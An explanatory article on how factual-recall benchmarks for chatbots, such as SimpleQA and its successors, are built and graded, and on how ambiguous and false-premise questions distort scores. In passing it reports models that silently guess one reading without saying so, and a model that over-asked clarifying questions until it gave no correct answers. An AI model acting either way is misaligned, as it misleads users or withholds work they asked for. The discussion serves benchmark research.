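# Scoring chatbots on little-known facts when the question is ambiguous or rests on a false premise

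## How chatbots are tested on little-known facts

A short-answer factual test measures how often a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, correctly answers brief factual questions. Developers publish scores in the reports that accompany new models, and outside evaluators use them to compare different companies' models. Most of the questions are about obscure facts, such as the winner of a minor engineering award or the founding date of a Colombian town. The best-known test of this kind is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail.

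### From question to score

Someone writes a question and stores the answer they believe is correct, called the reference answer. One SimpleQA question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", and its reference answer is Michio Sugeno. The evaluator sends the question to the model and saves the reply, which may be a bare name or several paragraphs. A grader, now usually another language model following written instructions, reads the question, the reference answer and the reply, then assigns a grade. The evaluator combines the grades for all the questions into a score.

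Nobody in this procedure goes back to find out who received the award. The mark records whether the reply agrees with the reference answer. This agreement is a good measure of whether the reply is true only if the reference answer is right and the question has no other right answer.

### Why the questions are obscure

Questions about common facts no longer separate one model from another. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) said one reason for creating a new test was that models had become too good at the older question sets TriviaQA (2017) and Natural Questions (2019) for either to be informative. In experiments without web search, *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) found that every model tested scored between 98.5% and 99.5% on questions within the models' knowledge, a range too narrow to rank them. On questions outside that knowledge, scores ran from 19% to 39%, partly because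 the models often declined to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, responded to the same trend. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, it dropped a general-knowledge test called MMLU-Pro from its main index and added a harder one of its own.

So evaluators turn to niche questions, which ask about facts that few documents record and that a model has rarely or never seen in training. With so few sources, the correct answers are also harder to verify. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) points out that some of the facts in SimpleQA may appear on only a handful of websites. If one of those sites has the date wrong, there are few others to check it against.

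Sources on rare facts also disagree fairly often, and Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test from such disagreements in *Blind Men and the Elephant*. They searched web pages that a standard quality filter would throw away, looked for pairs that gave incompatible accounts of the same fact, and kept a pair only if independent, authoritative sources supported both accounts. This left 1,094 questions. One is about Mother Teresa's birth date, which one website gives as August 26, 1910 and another as August 27. The best of the 32 models they tested gave both accounts on 52.4% of the questions and only one on nearly all the rest. In a test with a single reference answer, a reply that gave only one account would pass or fail depending on which account the question writer happened to use as the reference.

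A hired annotator can confirm that a web page contains the reference answer, but judging whether the page is right may take a specialist, and very few specialists exist for some niche questions.

### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

SimpleQA contains 4,326 questions. OpenAI hired people it calls AI trainers to browse the web and write the questions. Each question had to have a single, indisputable answer. Trainers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be correct, so they had to ask which city or which company. The answer also had to stay the same over time, so a question about a character's partner in a long-running television series had to name the season. Trainers linked to a page that supported the answer, and they could use only facts available by the end of 2023, so that models with training data up to that date could be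 tested on equal terms.

To make SimpleQA difficult, the trainer writing each question looked at replies from four OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one reply was wrong. For most of the project, all four were versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's main model family. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5 to include some easier questions and make the set more useful for testing smaller models. SimpleQA is therefore a collection of questions that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, rather than a sample of what people ask chatbots. The filter could also let through questions with wrong stored answers, because a model that gave the right answer would have been marked wrong.

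A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two agreed and the second trainer thought the answer was indisputable and would not change over time. Together, the trainers had to cite at least two different websites. This safeguard is perhaps weaker than it sounds, because Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions and both trainers may often have read the same article. After a further check on 1,000 questions, OpenAI estimated that about 3% of questions were faulty.

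The finished test was also hard for models from other companies. OpenAI's main model at the time, GPT-4o, answered 38.2% of the questions correctly, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9%.

### Three grades and three totals

A SimpleQA grader marks a reply correct if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. A reply is incorrect if any part of it contradicts the reference answer, even in a hedged sentence, and not attempted if it lacks some or all of the reference answer but doesn't contradict it. Wei and colleagues illustrate the grades with a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst, and his name is correct with or without the minutes of his goals. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is a reply that names both men. "I don't know" counts as not attempted,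 as does a suggestion that the user look it up.

Three totals follow from the grades:

- Accuracy is the number of correct replies divided by the number of all questions.
- Attempted accuracy is the number of correct replies divided by the number of questions the model tried to answer, which means the correct and incorrect ones together.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, that is, twice their product divided by their sum.

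Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, answers 30 incorrectly and does not attempt the other 20. Its accuracy is 50/100 = 0.50. Its attempted accuracy is 50/80 = 0.625. Its F1 score is (2 × 0.50 × 0.625) / (0.50 + 0.625), or about 0.556.

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. A model that answers one question out of 100, gets it right and declines the other 99 has an attempted accuracy of 1.00 and an accuracy of 0.01. The ordinary average of these is about 0.5, while F1 is about 0.02.

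A single score is not enough to compare models. On SimpleQA Verified, a revision of SimpleQA, Haas and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were almost equally reliable when they answered, with attempted accuracies of 55.9% and 54.1%. But Gemini attempted 98.9% of the questions and Claude only 35.5%, so their overall accuracies were 55.3% and 19.2%, and their F1 scores were 55.6 and 28.3. Claude's accuracy, about a third of Gemini's, may understate its knowledge, because it may have been able to answer some of the questions it declined.

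A change in a model's willingness to answer can also look like a change in knowledge. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 declined closed-book questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its accuracy was higher, but its net score, which takes errors into account, was slightly lower.

### What has succeeded SimpleQA

Researchers still use the original SimpleQA. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), for example, used its first 1,000 questions and OpenAI's grading instructions. The main successor is SimpleQA Verified, which researchers at Google made by cutting the original to 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates (119 of OpenAI's questions asked about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities), balanced the topics, dropped or corrected questions on which sources conflicted, and revised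 the grading instructions. They also discarded questions that all the leading models got right, to keep the test hard.

Evaluators run SimpleQA Verified in different ways. The model report *Thomson* (2026) uses the F1 score, while Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports plain accuracy because it is easier to interpret. Since August 2026, Epoch has also told models that the exercise is "a guessing game, not a test" and that a wrong answer carries no penalty. Epoch's *SimpleQA Verified* page explains that when models were given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. With the new instruction, the average rate of declining among the models Epoch retested fell from 15% to under 1%. Scores from before and after the change are not comparable, and Epoch retired the old ones.

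Two other tests cover similar ground with new questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced FACTS Parametric, which has 2,104 questions that reflect what users want to know, weighted towards less popular topics. Its makers kept only questions that five freely downloadable models all missed, had three people check each one, and required a Wikipedia page to support every answer. They added a fourth label, "unknown", for when the grader cannot tell whether a reply matches the reference answer. AA-Omniscience, the test that Artificial Analysis put into its index, has 6,000 questions, which a language model wrote from authoritative sources to cover facts that only an expert would know (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Models are told to answer only if confident, which is roughly the opposite of Epoch's instruction. The grader can call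 a reply partially correct, and the headline score subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

Models have improved quickly on these tests. The highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience was 39% in November 2025, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page now lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 67%. Claude Mythos Preview reached 70.2% on SimpleQA Verified in April 2026, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the model.

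### Memory and search

All the scores given so far come from models working without tools. Researchers call this closed-book or parametric testing. "Parametric" refers to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model retains. In a search-enabled test, the model can query a search engine and read the results before it replies, as many chatbots now do for their users.

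Chatbots answer these questions far more accurately when they can search. In *Decoupling Search from Reasoning*, Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues (2026) gave SimpleQA questions to five models that were already old by then, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The models averaged 30.8% accuracy without search and 87.7% with their developers' own search tools. Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect performance on SimpleQA Verified with tools switched on, and conclude that the test is suitable only for measuring memory. A score of 55% on it therefore reflects what a model retained from training, and is very weak evidence of how often a chatbot with search would mislead somebody who asked the same questions.

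Testing how well a chatbot uses search requires different questions from those that test its memory. Cheng and colleagues wrote a separate set, FACTS Search, in which many questions require the model to find one fact before it can look up the next. They gave every model the same search engine. The small model GPT-5 mini scored 16.0% on their memory test and 67.9% on their search test. Because the questions differ, the gap does not measure how much search helped.

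Search does not fix flawed questions either. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* found that some of the items models still missed with search available were unanswerable, such as questions about "the article mentioned" that named no article. Other missed items had reference answers that were wrong or depended on the date.

### Four ways a mark can mislead

For example, the question "What is the scientific name of the cane toad?" can get three different answers, each supported by a source. Zoologists long called the toad *Bufo marinus*, then *Chaunus marinus*, and now call it *Rhinella marina*, and books and web pages from each period are still in circulation.

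A mark on a question like this can mislead in four ways:

- The question may have several readings. "What did zoologists call the cane toad?" has a different right answer depending on the year the asker has in mind.
- The question may assume something untrue. If someone asks when zoologists renamed the toad from *Rhinella marina* to *Bufo marinus*, the best reply points out that the change went the other way, and the grader has no year to compare with the reference answer.
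- The reference answer may be wrong. An evaluator who copied *Bufo marinus* from an old field guide as the current name will fail every model that gives the current one.
- The model may hedge. It may offer *Rhinella marina*, add that the name has changed and advise the user to check a current database, and the grader must then decide how much of this counts as an answer.

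## Ambiguous questions

A reading is one definite question that a wording could express. A question is ambiguous when it has two or more reasonable readings with different right answers. For example, someone once asked Google, "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" The film premiered at a London cinema on 4 November 2001 and opened to the public on 16 November, so a test that stores only the later date will mark the earlier one wrong.

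Most people who ask when a film came out probably mean the day it opened to the public. Whether the premiere date is also a reasonable reading is a matter of judgment, and researchers with different standards for what counts as reasonable report very different amounts of ambiguity.

Many ambiguous questions are underspecified, meaning they leave out a detail such as a date, a place or an authority. Adding the detail leaves only one reading.

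### What ambiguity is not

Several other problems can also make a model's replies disagree with the reference answer, and adding a missing detail does not fix them.

"Recommend the best smartwatches available in 2023" is vague because people could judge "best" by any number of standards, so nobody can list the readings and store an answer for each. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) distinguishes vague questions from ambiguous ones but includes both in its counts of underspecified questions. Its totals are therefore somewhat too high as a measure of ambiguity in the narrower sense, where the readings can be listed.

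"Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" is difficult because the fact is obscure, but it has only one reading.

"Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" comes from a set of yes-or-no questions on which the evidence conflicts. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, explain that the collapse of Roman institutions supports "yes", while Islamic and Carolingian achievements support "no". Two historians can understand the question in the same way and still disagree. (The word "dark" is also vague, so Mother Teresa's disputed birth date is a cleaner case of conflicting sources.)

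"Where was *Snow White and the Huntsman* filmed in 2017?" has a false premise, because the film came out in 2012. An early language model wrote this question while trying to clarify an ambiguous one about where the film was shot.

### What a question can leave open

The table gives one real question for each kind of gap. The questions about Clay Matthews, Family Guy and New York appear in *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), and the one about rock comes from the same collection. The questions about the plant and the bird come from *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (Ma, Rayeed and colleagues, 2026), which examines tests that pair each question with a picture.

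| What is open | Question | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Which entity | How many sacks does clay matthews have in his career? | Clay Matthews Jr., 69.5; his son Clay Matthews III, 91.5 |
| What time | When does the new family guy season come out? | Season 15, September 25, 2016; season 16, October 1, 2017 |
| What place | The most common type of rock in Earth's crust is? | Oceanic crust, mafic rocks; continental crust, granite |
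| Which attribute | How big can this plant become? | Height; diameter |
| How fine a grain | When is the mating period of this bird? | The season, spring; the months, March to April |
| Whose authority | When was the city of new york founded? | Under the Dutch, 1624; under the English, who renamed it, 1664 |

A question can be ambiguous in more than one way. The cane toad's scientific name depends on the date and on whose classification the asker follows, since zoologists do not all adopt a new name at the same time.

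Ambiguity about grain is a special case because both answers may be true at once. A bird that mates in March and April does mate in spring, so a lenient grader could accept either answer. A grader couldn't do the same for Clay Matthews, because 69.5 is false of the son.

*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates ambiguity that is detectable from the wording, as in "Who won?", from ambiguity that only someone with the relevant knowledge will notice. The Clay Matthews question, for example, looks complete to anyone who has heard of only one Clay Matthews. Niche questions are especially prone to the second kind, because the person writing the question may have read a single web page and not know that another player, species or town has the same name.

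### AmbigQA and the search for every reading

Until 2020, the makers of factual tests generally assumed that each question had one answer. Min and colleagues checked this assumption on 14,042 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches with answers in Wikipedia. They asked crowdworkers to find every plausible answer using a search box limited to English Wikipedia. A worker who found several answers wrote a separate version of the question for each one, changing as few words as possible. An item in the finished set is therefore a list of question-and-answer pairs.

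Over half of the questions in the development and test portions had more than one answer, compared with 47% in the training portion. Two workers searched independently on each development and test question and a third reviewed their results, while each training question had only one worker. Min and colleagues think the lone workers missed some answers, so the amount of ambiguity a study finds depends partly on how hard people look for it.

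In a sample of 100 items, the most common source of ambiguity was an unclear event (39%). For example, a question about when Meredith and Derek marry in the television series Grey's Anatomy could refer to their informal marriage in season 5 or their legal one in season 7. Unclear properties (27%) and unclear entities (23%) came next, and only 13% of the items depended on time.

Min and colleagues scored a model on the whole set of answers. Precision is the share of the model's answers that match a reference answer, recall is the share of the reference answers that the model gave, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. (SimpleQA's F1 is a different quantity.) If a model gives only 16 November for the Harry Potter question, its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/2, so its F1 is (2 × 1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. On questions with several answers, their best model often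 stopped after one, and it had a precision of 49.6% and a recall of 25.3%.

They also trained a classifier to detect ambiguity from the question alone. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always guessing the more common label.

"Over half" is probably a high estimate, because the workers' task was to find as many plausible answers as they could, including the Harry Potter premiere. Huang and colleagues left AmbigQA's labels out of the main data for choosing their classifier because they thought the crowdworkers had applied inconsistent thresholds and a much finer notion of ambiguity than other datasets use.

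Later collections handled ambiguous questions differently. *SituatedQA* (2021) attached a date or a place to each question and stored the answer for that context. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) assembled 5,653 ambiguous questions, each with a clarifying question for the model to ask the user.

### Rewriting questions to add the missing detail

If ambiguity lowers scores, clearer wording should raise them. Huang and colleagues tested this in February 2026 on 3,824 questions from four tests: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and FRAMES. The last two contain questions that require several facts. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, first classified each question as fully specified or underspecified. It labelled 15.9% of TriviaQA questions and 53.4% of FRAMES questions underspecified.

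GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered all the questions without any supporting text, and both did worse on the underspecified ones. Those questions might also be harder, which could explain the gap, so the researchers had a language model rewrite each one while keeping the reference answer fixed. Each model answered the questions that the other had rewritten. The table shows their scores on the underspecified questions before and after rewriting, as graded by a language model.

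| Test | GPT-4o, before | GPT-4o, after | Gemini, before | Gemini, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 58.0% | 73.4% | 54.9% | 68.1% |
| HotpotQA | 42.2% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 60.5% |
| TriviaQA | 84.3% | 92.8% | 84.3% | 87.6% |
| FRAMES | 27.2% | 51.5% | 42.0% | 54.6% |

These gains are an upper limit on how much ambiguity lowers scores, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, because the rewriting model could see the reference answer and may have added clues as well as missing details. The researchers checked that the new questions shared few words with the answers, but a clue can help without sharing any. They did not rewrite any fully specified questions in the same way, which would have shown how much extra detail helps when nothing is missing.

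The sorting was also imperfect. Qwen3-4B agreed with existing labels on 71% of one set of questions and with an expert's on 77% of another. It flagged a question about who wrote the music known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes The Bride". The reference answer is Mendelssohn, and Gemini answered Wagner. The question confuses two pieces, Mendelssohn's "Wedding March" and Wagner's "Here Comes the Bride", so Gemini's answer was at least as good as the reference answer. When the reference answer is wrong, a rewriter that must preserve it will change the question to fit it, and the score will rise as if the rewrite had only removed ambiguity.

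### Removing a detail and watching what models do

Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, studied 369,837 real queries and found that false answers were more common when the query was underspecified. This is a correlation, so other differences between the queries could explain it. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, avoided this problem by asking each question twice, once in full and once without the person or thing it was about. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?", with the same reference answer. They tested five openly downloadable models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, on 142 such pairs.

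The models answered 98.3% of the complete questions. When the detail was missing, they asked for clarification or declined 33.7% of the time and answered the rest. The error rate among their answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. In 469 cases, a model answered both versions of a question. It was right only on the complete version in 97 of these cases and only on the shortened version in 20.

The models rarely indicated that they were guessing. Only 27 of 471 attempted answers to shortened questions (5.7%) either named the person or thing the model had assumed the question was about or mentioned that something was missing from the question.

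These questions are artificial, since nobody would normally ask "Of which tribe was this chief?" without having mentioned a chief. They are also an easy test, because the missing information is so obvious. Models seem to ask for clarification even less often when the wording looks natural. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models could often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but 80–95% of their replies to such questions just gave an answer. Anthropic's Claude models asked for clarification most often.

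Sadi and colleagues also nearly published the wrong final result, because both of their raters had marked many clarifying questions as incorrect answers, against the study's rules. The raters agreed closely with each other, and an earlier version of the paper reported the uncorrected figures. A review before the final analysis changed 247 grades. High agreement between graders is therefore weak evidence that they are grading ambiguous items properly, since they may share the same mistake.

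### Ambiguity in questions about pictures

In July 2026, Ma and colleagues audited two tests, E-VQA and InfoSeek. A typical item shows a picture of an animal, plant or building and asks for a fact from an encyclopedia article about it. They found that 59% of E-VQA questions and 47% of InfoSeek questions were ambiguous. In E-VQA, 27.5% of questions didn't specify a place or how precise it should be, 21.5% didn't specify an attribute and 10% didn't specify a time. The InfoSeek figures were 30.3%, 17.3% and 2%. These add up to 49.6% rather than 47%, perhaps because some questions were ambiguous in two ways.

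Most of the ambiguity arose because both tests used questions generated automatically from templates or database entries, a process that dropped qualifying words. One template generates questions about when a bird's mating period is. For one species, the reference answer is "Spring", although the article also gives months. Ma and colleagues changed the question to "Which season during the year is the mating period?"

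Repairs like this changed which of two systems, ReflectiVA and IBA, scored higher. On the original InfoSeek questions, ReflectiVA scored 37.3% and IBA 34.5%. After the repairs, ReflectiVA scored 38.1% and IBA 42.4%.

Ambiguity accounted for only part of this, because the researchers had also corrected 38.8% of InfoSeek's answers. They tried to separate the two effects using 664 questions for which one system had found the right article. That system's accuracy rose from 60.1% to 75.1% when only the question had been changed. It stayed at about 44% when only the answer had been changed, though there were just 70 such questions.

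The researchers reworded 48.5% of the questions in E-VQA, but no system's score changed by more than 1.2 percentage points. Finding the right article was much harder in this test, and a clearer question does little to help a system that is reading the wrong article. So the share of ambiguous questions in a test is a poor guide to how much ambiguity distorts its scores.

### Ambiguity and the prediction of errors

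Developers often try to predict which replies are wrong by measuring how uncertain a model is. One method samples several replies to the same question and treats widely varying answers as a sign that the model may be wrong. Ambiguous questions interfere with this method, because the model may answer one reading in some replies and another reading in others, and be right each time.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues give the example "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" The answer is 256 if one counts every level and 21 if one counts only those before the difficulty stops rising. A standard predictor, based on the spread of a model's answers, put the chance of error at 73.8%, although the model's answer was acceptable.

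They trained a second model to estimate how ambiguous each question was and used this to adjust the predicted chance of error. For Pac-Man, that chance fell to 0.0%. They then scored how well the predictions identified errors across the AmbigQA questions, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. With the model Qwen3-14B and a single measure of spread called semantic entropy, the score rose from 0.421 to as much as 0.513. Combining six measures of uncertainty gave a smaller gain, from 0.555 to 0.571.

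The ambiguity estimates were not very good. The second model gave Pac-Man a 0.53 chance of being ambiguous and "How many lines are there in a sonnet?" a 0.44 chance, although a sonnet has 14 lines on any ordinary reading. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also tuned their predictors on the same AmbigQA questions they reported results on, so the true gains may be smaller. Still, an evaluator who uses uncertainty to find bad answers should expect some flagged replies to be good answers to ambiguous questions.

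### Scoring by reading

When a question is ambiguous, a grader with only one reference answer cannot distinguish a false answer from one that is correct under another reading of the question. Scoring by reading solves this by storing an answer for each reasonable reading and checking the reply against the stored answer for the reading the chatbot claims to answer.

*Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) develops such a method for questions about Indian mutual funds, where public price records make it possible to compute the right answer for every reading. "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" has at least two readings. Over the same three years, the version people buy directly returned 14.72% a year, and the version they buy through a distributor, who takes a commission, returned 13.97%.

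The method has five steps:

1. List what the question leaves open, such as the version of the fund or whether the investor paid in all at once or monthly.
2. Keep only the gaps that are material, meaning that filling them differently moves the answer by more than a set tolerance. For fund returns the tolerance was 5% of the reference answer or half a percentage point, whichever was larger.
3. Compute a reference answer for each remaining reading.
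4. Record the figure in the reply and the basis that the reply states for it.
5. Compare the figure with the reference answer for that basis.

A reply can fail in two ways. It may attach a figure to the wrong basis, for instance by giving 14.72% as the distributor version's return. Or it may give a figure that is right under one reading without telling the user which reading that is, which Yadav and colleagues call a silent reading. The two HDFC returns differ by 0.75 percentage points, only slightly more than the tolerance of 0.74, so checking the number alone would be unreliable. The researchers instead judged the version from the label in the reply.

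The same method works for Clay Matthews. "Clay Matthews III had 91.5 sacks" is correct, "Clay Matthews Jr. had 91.5" is wrong, and "91.5" is a silent reading. AmbigQA's basic score would accept all three, because 91.5 is on the list of answers. AmbigQA also had a stricter score, which gave more credit when the wording of the model's rewritten question was closer to the worker's, so a good rewrite could lose credit for using different words.

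Yadav and colleagues gave eleven models questions with a missing detail, along with data that covered each possible reading. Of the 713 usable answers, 149 silently assumed one reading, and five models produced 140 of these. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol named the missing detail in every answer that the researchers could score with confidence.

On their own, language-model graders often miss replies that choose one reading of an ambiguous question without saying so. GPT-6.1 Sol graded replies from a related experiment, using the data and an explanation of each field but no information about what the user had meant. It caught every figure with a false label, yet passed 42 of 52 replies that silently chose one reading of a vaguely worded question. This is defensible, because such replies do answer the question as the user asked it. To catch them, a grader would need either instructions that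 require replies to state their reading or the full list of reference answers. Yadav and colleagues recommend the list but did not test whether it helps a grader.

Someone also has to list the possible readings. In that study, the possible versions of a fund were in public records. For obscure facts, the list will often be incomplete, as the AmbigQA workers' results suggest, and a correct answer to an unlisted reading will still be marked wrong.

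### Four replies to an ambiguous question

A chatbot can respond to "When was the city of New York founded?" in at least four ways. It can silently pick a reading and reply "1624". It can state the reading it has chosen, as in "1624, if you count from the Dutch settlement." It can answer both readings, giving 1624 for the Dutch settlement and 1664 for the English takeover and renaming. Or it can ask which event the user means.

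Silently picking one reading of a question serves the user when nearly everyone who asks it means the same thing. Someone who asks when a film came out nearly always wants the release date, and mentioning the premiere would only waste their time. But if the chatbot picks the wrong reading, the user has no way of noticing, because the date is real and a search will confirm it.

Stating which reading of the question the chatbot is answering takes a few words and lets the user spot a mismatch. This works best when one reading is more likely but others are realistic, or when there are too many readings to list. For example, somebody who asks when the new season of a long-running series comes out needs the latest season's number and release date, not a list of every season's date.

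Answering every reading is better when there are only two or three and each answer is short, and it spares the user a second message. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), a model that set out the readings with their answers did better than a system that asked a clarifying question first. The clarifying questions sometimes asked about the wrong detail or failed to distinguish between the readings. Giving several answers is risky on a test with a single reference answer, because a grader following SimpleQA's rules may decide that one of the answers contradicts the reference.

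Asking the user to clarify makes sense when the answer depends on something only the user knows, or when a full answer to each reading would be long. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) tested instructions to ask only if at least two plausible readings have different answers that the model can reliably give. If a model has figures for only one Clay Matthews, there is no point in asking which one the user means.

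Even when a model is right to ask a clarifying question, it can ask about the wrong thing or fail to use the answer. *FinInteract* (2026) tested search agents on 173 ambiguous financial questions. The agents answered 93–95% correctly when the researchers resolved the ambiguity for them, but at most 28.9% when they had to resolve it by asking.

Models can also ask for clarification too often. Yadav and colleagues prompted one model to check whether its data matched the question before answering. Its wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, but its questions to the user rose from 1 to 33 and its plainly correct answers fell from 11 to none. Even when the data were clearly labelled and no clarification was needed, it asked 21 times out of 53. Yadav and colleagues recommend that an assistant use any information it already has about the user, otherwise state its interpretation and name the important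 alternatives, and ask only when it has no basis for an answer. This seems right for most factual questions, where reading an extra clause takes the user less time than another exchange.

### Whether to delete ambiguous questions

Many test makers try to exclude ambiguous questions, as OpenAI did with SimpleQA. A model that knows all the facts can still fail an ambiguous question by choosing the other reading, so the question partly measures luck. Enough of these questions can reverse a ranking, as may have happened on InfoSeek. Deleting them also takes much less work than listing every reading.

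The main objection is that people do ask ambiguous questions. AmbigQA's questions came from Google searches. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected the queries that three junior researchers put to an AI research assistant over two weeks, and examined 203 that the three had reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 of these, the final wording included information missing from the first. The missing information was a limit such as a period, place or population in 45% of the 176, a precise term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. Three people are a very small sample, and their questions were more complex than those in a factual test. Even so, they had research training and still often left out something they needed.

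Wen and colleagues then removed such details from the questions in existing tests. The assistants' reports met the original request less well, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before. Neither a test made up only of clear questions nor a check of the citations would reveal this weakness.

Deletion also depends on finding the ambiguous questions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are ambiguous and a classifier is right 75% of the time on both ambiguous and clear questions, which is close to what Huang and colleagues achieved. It will flag 75 ambiguous questions and 225 clear ones, so three-quarters of the deletions will be mistakes. Human reviewers may do better, but they will overlook readings they have never heard of.

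How to handle an ambiguous question should depend on what the test is for. If the test measures how much a model remembers, an ambiguous question adds noise, and the test maker should rewrite or delete it. Rewriting is usually better, because deletion would remove many questions about subjects, such as the cane toad, for which sources disagree on names and dates. If the test measures how well a chatbot serves its users, the original wording should stay in a separate set, where evaluators can score the answers by reading them and report how often the model told the user which question it was answering.

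## What a false premise is

A presupposition is an assumption built into a question that must be true for the question to have a direct answer. "What day does John go to his weekly piano lesson?" presupposes that John takes weekly piano lessons. If he doesn't, no day of the week is right. A false-premise question has at least one false presupposition.

### Testing for a presupposition

A sentence's presupposition remains when someone negates the sentence or turns it into a question, while an ordinary implication does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "It's the knave that stole the tarts," which presupposes that somebody stole the tarts and implies that the knave did something illegal. "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" and "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" still presuppose the theft, but neither implies that the knave broke the law.

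Applying the test to a question means filling in a possible answer and negating the result. "John goes to his weekly piano lesson on Tuesday" becomes "John doesn't go to his weekly piano lesson on Tuesday", and he has a weekly lesson either way. Similarly, for the niche question "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", both "It was Michio Sugeno who received the award in 2010" and "It wasn't Michio Sugeno who received the award in 2010" presuppose that somebody received it that year.

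Another test is to imagine a surprised listener interrupting. Yablo's *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* gives the example "I'm picking my guru up at the airport." The listener could say "Hey, I didn't know you had a guru", but it would be odd to say "Hey, I didn't know you were going to the airport", because the trip is what the speaker is announcing.

These tests identify what a question presupposes, but somebody still has to check whether the presupposition is true. John's friends would notice at once if he had no piano lessons, but hardly anyone would notice if the award question named a year in which nobody received the award.

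### The present King of France

Philosophers have long disagreed about how to interpret sentences like "The present King of France is bald", given that France has no king. Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, took the sentence to mean that exactly one person is now King of France and that person is bald. The first part is false, so the whole sentence is false. "The present King of France is not bald" then has two readings. It is false if it means that France has a king who is not bald, and true if it means only that France has no bald king.

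Strawson (1950) rejected this analysis in *On Referring*. He argued that someone who calls the king bald presupposes that there is a king, but does not assert it. As Cohen (2008) explains in *Strawson*, a speaker who fails to refer to anyone has not attributed anything to anyone, so the statement is neither true nor false.

The two accounts suggest different reference answers to a question such as "Which countries has the present King of France visited?" On Russell's account, "The present King of France has visited Spain" is false, and so is the same sentence about any other country, so an evaluator could store "none". On Strawson's account, none of these sentences is true or false, so the question has no direct answer, and the evaluator should store a statement that France has no king. A model that replies "None" would be correct under the first reference answer but probably not under the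 second.

According to Tensmeyer's *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work*, Russell later called how to use the word "false" here "purely a verbal question". An evaluator can mostly avoid taking sides, because "France has no king" is a good reply on either account. It also tells the user why the list of countries is empty. But a grader may mark that reply as not attempted if the only stored answer is "none", so the stored answer should include the correction even if the evaluator also accepts "none".

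People's judgments don't consistently favour either philosopher. Schoubye (2009), in *Descriptions, truth value intuitions, and questions*, lists pairs of similar sentences that people tend to judge differently. For example, they hesitate over "The king of France read Anna Karenina" but readily call "The king of France wrote Anna Karenina" false. Schoubye proposes that people call such a sentence false when they judge it against a particular question the context raises, which here is presumably who wrote the book. If so, a plain "No" is a reasonable reply to "Did the King of France write Anna Karenina?", even though the question has a false presupposition.

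### What can be false

Four kinds of false premise matter most for factual tests.

| What fails | Question | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Which countries has the present King of France visited? | France has no king. |
| Uniqueness | What is the former scientific name of the cane toad? | It has had more than one, including *Bufo marinus* and *Chaunus marinus*. |
| An event | Who won the men's football World Cup in 2020? | There was no World Cup that year. |
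| Who did it | When did Google release SimpleQA? | OpenAI released SimpleQA. Google released SimpleQA Verified. |

Asking for "the former name" of the toad wrongly assumes that it had only one, which is easy to miss because the assumption depends on the word "the". On Russell's account, a sentence containing a phrase like "the former name" or "the present King of France" is false if nothing fits the description or if several things do. In practice the two cases are quite different, because nobody can name a present King of France, but either of the toad's old names is a sensible answer. The question could just as well count as ambiguous, and asking for the name immediately before *Rhinella marina* would fix it.

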